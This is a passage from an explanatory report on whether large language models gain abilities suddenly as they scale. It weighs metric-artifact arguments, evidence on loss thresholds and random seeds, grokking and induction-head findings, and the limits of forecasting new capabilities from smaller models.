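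A further complaint is that Schaeffer and colleagues drew some of their curves with accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The logarithm is a sensible choice for testing their formula, because it turns pᴸ into L times the logarithm of p, which is minus L times the loss. But Berti and colleagues are right that exact-match accuracy still rises steeply on an ordinary axis. Schaeffer and colleagues' own account implies this, so their claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics is too strong. Better statistics show that the small models had some ability, but they don't remove the steep rise in whole correct answers.

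A bigger problem is that the test used only four models, and none was available between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. That 26-fold gap includes the 13-billion-parameter size at which Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition. Four models are too few to rule out a jump inside the gap, just as too few models made it hard to establish a jump in the first place.

### The BIG-Bench survey and the image models

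The second test covered models that Schaeffer and colleagues could not query. They reasoned that if an ability really appears at a certain size, it should show up under any reasonable score, so they checked which of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics ever showed a jump. To find jumps, they divided the difference between the best and worst scores by the median change in score from one model size to the next.

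For example, Berti and colleagues imagine four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The scores rise by 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median step is 10 points. Dividing the total gain of 85 points by the median step gives 8.5. If the four models had improved by equal steps, the result would be 3.

At most five of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, the formula had to give more than 100 for a case to count, which is so strict that their jump from 20% to 90% would not come close. But Schaeffer and colleagues also used Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities, which doesn't depend on the formula. Only four metrics showed emergence on that list, and two of them accounted for more than 92% of cases, namely exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit if the right option has the highest probability.

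The 92% figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, because the metrics would then account for most emergent abilities even if the choice of metric made no difference. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, which reduces this problem because other metrics could have shown the same jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, or about 88,000 combinations (they write about a million). With that many curves, a few would probably appear to show jumps by chance.

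"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped. It used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

In their third test, they tried to produce jumps in the scores of models that recognise or reconstruct images, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained a family of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored each network by the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, this score rose sharply at a certain network size. They produced similar curves with networks that classify handwritten characters and digits, by giving credit only when a network got every image in a group right.

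The image experiments show that the choice of score alone can create a jump in a network that improves smoothly, but they don't show that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models, and that some jumps might be real while others come from the metric.

### Could anyone have dated the gain?

One might reply to Schaeffer and colleagues that people often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. On this view, exact match measures what matters, and a jump in exact match is a jump in usefulness, however the token probabilities changed.

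They can accept this. They say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that researchers who prefer exact match should use enough questions to measure low scores. As Havlík reads them, their point is that an ability considered emergent because it is unpredictable may no longer count as emergent if a different metric makes it more predictable, not that researchers should stop using metrics like exact match. A forecaster could then follow the smooth score and convert it into an exact-match score at the end.

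Converting per-token accuracy, p, into accuracy on whole answers is of limited help to forecasters because it magnifies small errors in p. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the next model will have p = 0.9, give or take 0.05. On ten-token answers, the model would get about 20% right at p = 0.85 and about 60% at p = 0.95. On 100-token answers, raising p from 0.97 to 0.99 raises the share of correct answers from 5% to 37%. A small error in predicting p can therefore lead to a large error in predicting when the model will become useful.

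How accurate a model must be to be useful also depends on the user. Someone who checks every answer may be happy with a 35% success rate, which requires a per-token accuracy of p = 0.9 on ten-token answers. Someone who wants to let the model work unchecked may need 99%, which requires p = 0.999, or a hundredth of the errors per token. So even if accuracy improves smoothly, the model can become useful to different users at very different times.

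All this assumes that somebody has measured p on the task. Schaeffer and colleagues worked with existing models, on tasks where others had already reported a jump. They showed that performance would have improved smoothly under the right score. To show that the jump was foreseeable, they would have had to predict a larger model's score from smaller models before seeing it. Wei and colleagues plotted the loss on six emergent tasks and say this did not let them predict the scale at which an ability would appear.

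The metric argument therefore shows that ability was improving smoothly behind some of the jumps in score, and that it was a mistake to infer from scores of zero that nothing was improving. But this does not mean that anyone could have predicted when GPT-3 would become good at addition.

### Choosing a fair smooth score

Critics can also object that Schaeffer and colleagues knew where the jumps were and then picked a score that removed them. With enough scores to choose from, one can probably smooth out almost any jump. The objection is only partly fair, because Schaeffer and colleagues derived their prediction from a simple model before rescoring the outputs, and because loss, the quantity that training reduces, is hardly an arbitrary choice. Token edit distance is easier to criticise as arbitrary.

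In 2022, Wei and colleagues warned that scoring by exact match can make small improvements look like emergence, but they called this an incomplete explanation at best. On three BIG-Bench tasks that ask the model to write an answer, they found the jump under every available metric, including several that give partial credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer part of this objection well by pointing out that giving partial credit does not make a metric smooth. BLEU, a standard score for translations, compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text. It combines the four results by multiplying them, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect copy of a three-word reference gets zero, because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU and a similar metric called ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.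 The jump in French-to-English translation that Berti and colleagues cite as evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues was measured with BLEU.

On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA's loss improved even while its scores were close to chance, which supports the argument that the metric produces the sudden gains. But on the three tasks with written answers, they also saw an "elbow" in the loss at the model size where the scores began to rise sharply. A single scaling law would not produce an elbow. Wei and colleagues describe it from the graph without testing it statistically, so it is only suggestive evidence against the metric argument.

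A smooth score can also mislead in the opposite direction, by improving when the ability has not. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using the Brier score, where lower is better. On an exam with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores half that, 0.75, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

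Improvement down to 0.75 need not reflect any knowledge, since only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing. Du and colleagues apply this threshold to the LaMDA results. They suspect that the published scores are divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks, which would fit a real jump in ability quite well.

The probability of the correct option has a similar weakness. A model that is learning to write fluent text may give more probability to right and wrong answers alike. Wei and colleagues found a related pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. The average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers moved together until models reached a certain size, then separated, and accuracy rose substantially at that point. Accuracy on such a test depends on the gap between right and wrong options, and a smooth curve for the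 right option alone can hide a sudden change in that gap.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues looked for thresholds that would still appear under smooth scoring. They trained more than 30 language models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models also shared tokenization and architecture, so the researchers could compare them by their loss on the training text instead of by size. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks and saved copies of the three main models about every 43 billion tokens during training.

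Models with the same loss did about equally well on a benchmark, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, performance was no better than random guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then it climbed. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

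They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but only towards the 0.75 that a model gets by guessing.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" proposes calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Wei and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2022, when they plotted MMLU scores against models' loss on Wikipedia text. This definition can also explain why abilities seem to appear at a certain size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ability appears once loss falls below 2.2, that loss can never fall below 1.7, and that each tenfold increase in size halves the part above 1.7. If a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss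 of 2.7, one with 10 billion will have a loss of 2.2, so the ability will appear just above 10 billion parameters. A model trained on more text can reach the same loss at a smaller size.

This is the best direct evidence against the claim that scoring explains everything. But Du and colleagues say that performance "gradually climbs" after the threshold, so the evidence shows a flat stretch followed by a rise, not an abrupt jump. Their results therefore support the claim Wei kept, that extrapolating from the flat part fails, better than the claim he was willing to give up, that the rise is abrupt.

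The evidence is also narrow, because the two benchmarks that Du and colleagues rescored, MMLU and C-Eval, are both multiple-choice exams. The threshold may only mark when a model learns how to answer in that format. Du and colleagues can reply that RACE, a reading test with a similar format, showed no flat stretch. They think MMLU and C-Eval have one because their questions are harder.

A forecaster also cannot rely on a loss of 2.2 as the threshold for other models. Du and colleagues note that the value depends on the text and the tokens, so losses from models with different training data are not directly comparable. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others in which two models had matching loss but very different abilities. The threshold also became visible only after some models had crossed it. Someone with only the higher-loss models would have seen four flat lines and had no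 reason to pick 2.2.

### Examples in the prompt

Most of the tests that Wei and colleagues collected put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. Lu and colleagues (2023) suspected that these examples were the real source of many emergent abilities. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested four families of models (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than random guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar with nonsense words.

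Lu and colleagues concluded that scores improved on many tasks at once because the models had acquired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, rather than many separate reasoning abilities. If they are right, in-context learning may account for dozens of supposedly distinct emergent abilities.

If in-context learning explained many of the sudden gains, there would be fewer surprises left to explain, but we would still have to ask whether in-context learning itself arrives suddenly. And if a user can get a correct answer by adding two examples to a prompt, the model can do the task, whatever we call the underlying skill.

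Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion still holds for newer models, which do far better on tests of mathematics and science than the models in the study. High scores alone aren't enough to show that it fails, because developers now train models to follow instructions and reason step by step, and that training could have replaced the examples in the prompt. Researchers should still make the comparison that the study identifies. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a model with examples, without them, and with instructions only, and treating the prompt as part of what the test measures.

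### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies cover more models but still disagree. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, analysed the scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Average performance changed gradually with size, and on some benchmarks the largest models did worse.

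The sample is an improvement because it does not rely on a handful of famous models. But it mixes models with different training data, which may reach a threshold at different sizes, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did in arithmetic. An average over many such families could look smooth even if every family had a jump, so the result does not rule out jumps within a family.

Berti and colleagues also describe a controlled experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and checked how many of the facts a model learned. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of the facts, even though it saw each one thousands of times. Above that share, it learned them. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text, a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring can't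 be the cause.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that scoring explains some reported jumps but not others. Part of its evidence comes from changes during a single training run, as does the evidence in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. However, sudden gains during training need not correspond to sudden gains as model size increases.

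A recent result suggests that both sides overlooked luck. Developers usually train one model of each size. For the main task in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 of each size, changing only the random seed. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints about the position of each digit, and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

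At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers well and others hardly at all, with few in between. As models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once more of them succeeded than failed.

Suppose 10% of training runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next, and successful runs score 90% while the rest score zero. The average score rises from 9% to 54%, but a developer who trains only one model of each size will probably see a jump from 0% to 90%. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sharp jump or a steady rise from the same experiment by picking particular seeds.

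To check whether exact match had created the two groups, they replaced it with a continuous equivalent, the worst loss on any single token of the answer. The groups remained, so the scoring had not produced this part of the pattern, and each model had either largely learned the method or not learned it.

There was also a real threshold. Below three layers, or with too little width, no model succeeded with any seed. Above it, a split between successful and failed runs appeared abruptly. This happened at a smaller size than the one where most runs succeeded, so a researcher who trained only one model per size would tend to overestimate the size the task requires.

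Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, replaced part of its final layers with random numbers, and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently with only 10% MMLU questions.

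The two groups appeared again in the loss on the MMLU questions, and a statistical test indicated that the split was very unlikely to be due to chance. The loss on ordinary training text showed no such split, so it could not have been used to predict which models would fail.

A score near zero on MMLU means that the model did not even produce a valid choice of option, so much of the difference between the groups was in learning the format rather than the subject matter. The models were also small and partly rebuilt, and nobody has trained enough copies of a frontier model to see whether its abilities vary in the same way. If they do, a forecaster near the threshold would have to estimate both the chance that a training run succeeds and how well a successful model performs. One earlier model of each size gives very little information about the chance of success.

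## Do abrupt changes happen inside a network while it learns?

Abrupt changes do happen inside networks as they learn, at least in small ones. Researchers can follow a network through training by saving copies of it at intervals, known as checkpoints, and testing each one. In the best-understood case, the mechanism behind a new ability formed gradually, well before the test scores improved. In other cases, the mechanism and the ability appeared at about the same time.

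### Grokking

The best-known example comes from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the symbols didn't show that 12 comes after 11. The researchers trained the network on half of the possible equations and kept the other half for testing.

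The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. But it had only memorised them. It barely improved at the other equations until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement "grokking".

Grokking looks sudden partly because the graph shows training steps on a logarithmic axis. The rise in this run may have lasted as many as 900,000 of the million steps. The delay is more surprising than the speed, since anyone who stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

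The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network trained on about 25 to 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the delay five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and test scores rose roughly together.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in networks that learn from images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but loss on new examples is low only when the weights are neither too large nor too small. A network whose weights are too large can therefore memorise its examples quickly and generalise only after the weights have shrunk.

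### A mechanism that forms before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

The network turns numbers into angles, like positions on a dial with 113 marks. To add 50 and 80 on this dial, you turn the pointer 50 marks and then another 80, and it passes the top once and stops at 17. The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. For each possible answer c to a + b, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle for one unit. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

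One dial would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. Suppose each unit turns the pointer by 14 marks. An answer that is 8 too high is off by 112 marks, which is almost a full circle, so its cosine is 0.998. The network avoids this problem by using five dials, on which one unit is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks, and adding the cosines. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4.

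Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the network's output. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies that correspond to these dials, and improved slightly when they removed all the other frequencies instead.

They then used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a jump and are causally connected with it. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after deleting those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies more on the mechanism and less on memory. The measures divide training into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training sums).

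| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | The network depends more and more on the five frequencies |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

The mechanism therefore took about 8,000 epochs to form while the loss on new sums stayed flat. That loss is a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring did not cause the delay. The memorised answers were presumably interfering with the network's answers to new sums until weight decay removed them. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which favours solutions that work with small weights.

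Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on this task without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. But Power and colleagues produced their most dramatic example without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause of grokking.

Progress measures of this kind are more useful for explaining a jump than for forecasting one. Calculating the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 would have required knowing which five frequencies the finished network would use. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no way to predict when the jump will come.

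Later work suggests that the same method is common but not universal. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. The generator also used periodic features. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier evidence that networks can learn different mechanisms for the same task under different training settings.

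A simple mechanism can also look complicated if researchers analyse it the wrong way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that networks multiply modulo a prime by turning multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Researchers had thought that networks used nearly every frequency for this task, but the paper argues that they had looked for the frequencies that suit addition. A progress measure based on those frequencies could easily have missed the mechanism as it formed.

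### Induction heads

Lu and colleagues think that in-context learning explains many emergent abilities. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers at Anthropic and found that in-context learning itself appears suddenly, early in training.

They connect the change with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more probable. This usually takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records, for each token, which token came before it. The induction head then finds a token whose record matches the current token, and makes the token it found more probable. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

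Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period.

The change also appeared as a bump in the overall training loss. Loss normally falls more and more slowly, and this was the only stretch in which it began to fall faster. The effect of learning an ability such as arithmetic would be far too small to see on that curve, because the ability affects so few tokens.

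Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, at least in small models. One-layer models normally can't form these heads, and they showed no sudden improvement. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved too, and models with more layers improved earlier. Disabling induction heads in small models without the usual neuron layers removed almost all in-context learning.

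The evidence for large models is mostly correlational. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for these models and did not disable any of their heads. The models may have learned at that moment to use several layers together, which could have produced both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning.

This result also doesn't fully connect to Lu's explanation of emergent abilities. The measure of in-context learning ended at about 0.4 in both small and large models, so the formation of induction heads doesn't by itself explain why worked examples helped large models so much more. Using earlier text to predict the next word is a broader skill than solving a new task from two examples.

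### Sparse attention patterns

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for sudden changes in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs per size, each with a different seed. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and had 154 checkpoints.

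They tested four simple abilities, each with a single prompt.

| Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Finish the second copy of a string of numbers |
| In-context repetition | Complete a split word as it was completed earlier in the text |
| Pattern completion | Give the next number in a numbered list |
| Indirect object identification | Name the right one of two people, such as Mary rather than John |

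A model counted as having an ability once it gave the correct token the highest probability. On the copying task, models of the same size learned at very different times in different runs, and some runs of the smaller models never learned. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, so the jump did not depend on a pass-or-fail score.

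The jumps coincided with changes in attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, then combines their information using those weights. Before the copying ability appeared, two of the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one put its weight on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these patterns mattered by inserting the attention weights from the first checkpoint with the ability into the checkpoint before it, changing nothing else. They tried each head separately, then patched up to 16 of those that helped most. This recovered most of the gain, so the earlier checkpoint could do the task once its attention was in the right places. Patching more heads generally helped more, and copying needed both of its heads.

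The experiment shows that attention was what the network lacked shortly before the ability appeared. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the patch typically brings the ability forward by about 0.7% of training. It doesn't show that the rest of the network was ready 20,000 steps earlier. The gaps between checkpoints could also hide a gradual change, because a pattern that took 800 steps to form would look instantaneous.

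Using one prompt per task is another limitation. Baherwani and colleagues found that different prompts for the same task can succeed at different times, so an average over many prompts might rise less steeply. The important heads did overlap between copying prompts, on average almost five times as much as expected by chance, though only 1.4 times as much in one of seven runs.

### Why some attention patterns are hard to learn

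Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the ideal pattern. In one task, the network saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on three of the original bits and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1.

The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. Each drop came when the network learned to produce one of the output bits. When the researchers pushed every head's attention towards the correct bits, the network learned almost immediately and the flat stretches disappeared.

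The hardest patterns involved about half of the original bits. One likely reason is that there are more ways to choose half of the bits than any other number of them. Out of 16 bits, there are 560 ways to choose three and 12,870 ways to choose eight, but only one way to choose all 16. With 32 original bits, almost no network learned anything within 10,000 steps unless each new bit depended on one original bit or on all of them.

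A second task used cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The network was given successive rows and had to infer which of 256 rules had produced them. The flat stretch grew with the length of the rows, and with 512 cells per row the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Giving the network help with attention shortened the flat stretch to about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

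These experiments suggest why larger models learn sooner. Adding attention heads improved results on both tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern independently. If each head had a 5% chance of finding the pattern by a certain step, the chance that at least one found it would be 34% with eight heads, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. The probability of success would then rise steadily with size, even though each run either finds the pattern or does not.

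More parameters do not always help. Networks with eight or twelve layers failed at the task with random bits, which a one-layer network learned reliably. A different architecture, MLP-Mixer, learned that task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on cellular automata. So the size at which an ability appears may depend on the architecture.

### How randomness changes a scaling plot

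Suppose a training run scores 90% if it learns a skill and zero if it doesn't, and the share of runs that learn the skill rises gradually as models double in size. The table shows the average score over many runs and the scores that three developers get when each trains one model of every size.

| Relative size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
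|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 16 | 95% | 85.5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Developers A and B each see a single jump, but the jump comes at different sizes. With these numbers, about 72% of developers would see one jump, and about 27% would see the score fall at some point, as developer C does. No developer would see the gradual rise in the average.

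Zhao and colleagues found a split between runs in grammar as well as in long addition. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary, "will". A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data, but they gave different answers on the test.

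Most three-layer models scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. The six-layer models followed a single rule more consistently. Most scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the wrong rule.

Averaging over seeds does not always remove a jump. The training data also contained statements for the models to copy, some with a structure that favoured the correct rule. When statements with that structure reached 10% of the copying examples, the average score rose from near zero to about 80%, because the share of successful runs had risen quickly.

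Averages can also hide improvement. On a task where models had to count through longer sequences than they were trained on, the average score first fell and then rose as networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving with width, but at some widths fewer runs succeeded.

Some runs that fail to learn an ability might learn it with more training. If runs learn at random times and training stops after a fixed number of steps, some will have the ability at the end and others won't. This fits the results of Baherwani and colleagues. It is less clear that more training would help a model that has settled on the wrong rule of grammar.

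### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how models could learn skills suddenly while their loss follows a smooth scaling law. It supposes that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, or "quanta", which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

They also assume that usefulness follows a power law: the k-th most common piece is needed for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. Each prediction needs at most one piece, and having that piece lowers its loss by a fixed amount. After a network has learned the n most common pieces, the loss it could still remove comes from the rarer ones, whose combined share of predictions is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters,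 this remaining loss is also a power law in model size.

For example, if α is 1, a network that has learned the ten most common pieces lacks what it needs for about 6% of predictions, and one that has learned the hundred most common lacks it for about 0.6%. The hundredth piece matters for only about one prediction in 16,000. Learning it may completely change those predictions, but the effect on the average loss would be too small to notice.

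Michaud and colleagues trained networks on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many pieces of knowledge at once. This is plausible but makes the theory harder to test, since enough small steps can add up to almost any smooth curve.

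*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps.

*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) reaches a similar result without assuming a power law. It models a network as stuck behind a series of barriers. If the barriers' heights follow an exponential distribution, so that high barriers are rarer than low ones, and the waiting time grows exponentially with a barrier's height, then the waiting times follow a power law. A network can therefore acquire skills abruptly after long and varied delays.

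### Percolation

In the quantization model, a network learns each skill in a separate jump. In a phase transition, by contrast, many small changes together change the whole system. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues have applied one model of phase transitions, percolation, to emergence in neural networks. Percolation describes how scattered connections join into one large cluster.

Suppose a network learns random links between a very large number of items, and can answer a question about two items only if a chain of links joins them. Below an average of one link per item, the items form small separate groups, and almost no pair is connected. Above that average, one large group appears. At 1.5 links per item, it contains about 58% of the items, so about 34% of pairs are connected. At two links per item, it contains about 80% of the items, and about 63% of pairs are connected.

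The network gains links at a steady rate, yet its ability to answer questions stays near zero and then climbs. The climb is continuous, so percolation predicts a flat stretch followed by a rise, not a vertical jump. Du and colleagues found a similar shape when they plotted exam scores against loss. (A phase transition alone would not satisfy Krakauer and colleagues, who also want a new and simpler description of the network.)

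Percolation also implies that the number of links keeps growing while the score is flat, so a researcher who can see inside the network could measure progress before the score rises. But the researcher would need to know what the links are and how many the task requires, and nobody knows this for most abilities of language models.

### From small models to large ones

Long-delayed grokking is probably a poor model of how large language models train. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on fewer than 4,000 sums, repeated up to 40,000 times, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. When the researchers used enough data, the gap between training loss and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a delay, so sudden learning does not require prior memorisation.

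Induction heads are better evidence that results from small models carry over to larger ones, because the same change occurred in models of many sizes. The new results on attention are less certain to generalise. The largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied has less than 1/400 as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, and they say it is an open question whether larger models learn more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

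More complicated abilities could look either smoother or more abrupt. Writing a working program presumably takes many separate skills. If each skill improves the result a little, performance will rise gradually even though the network learns each skill suddenly. If the program fails whenever one skill is missing, performance will stay at zero until the network learns the last one. The small-model experiments don't establish which case is more common.

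Researchers would have to look inside large models to check each ability, and they have done this for only a handful. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent have not been tested for an internal mechanism.

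## Can a sudden gain be forecast from smaller or earlier models?

Sudden gains can sometimes be forecast, but seldom far ahead. Researchers have used language models that still scored at chance on a test to forecast when models trained with up to about four times the compute would start to do better. Within a single training run, one researcher has forecast an ability about 1,000 steps before it appeared. In all these cases, someone had already identified the ability and knew how to test for it.

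### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can forecast a large model's loss from small ones, but not which specific abilities it will have. Being able to forecast the loss makes developers more willing to pay for training the large model. One of the paper's examples of an ability that was hard to forecast was GPT-3's ability to add numbers.

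OpenAI tried to narrow this gap with GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, it forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute, and its success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most 1/1,000. The smaller models could already solve some of those problems. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, consider such a forecast much easier than forecasting an ability while every existing model still performs no better than chance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, point out that OpenAI did not disclose its method and admitted it could not predict some abilities.

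Even the loss can be hard to forecast if the small models are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate up to 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit.

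Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A forecaster who skips the tuning may therefore mistake the effect of badly chosen settings for a property of small models.

Forecasting much further ahead is risky even with good tuning. The fitted curve includes a floor, the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, and results from small models barely constrain it. Suppose a small model has a loss of 4 and a model ten times larger has a loss of 3. One curve through both points has a floor of 2 and halves the rest of the loss with every tenfold increase in size. Another has a floor of 1 and cuts the rest by a third. Between the two models, the curves never differ by more than about 0.04, but for a model 100 times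 larger than the second one, they predict losses of 2.25 and 1.89. Lourie and colleagues found that real fits also agreed near the data and diverged further out.

### Counting rare successes

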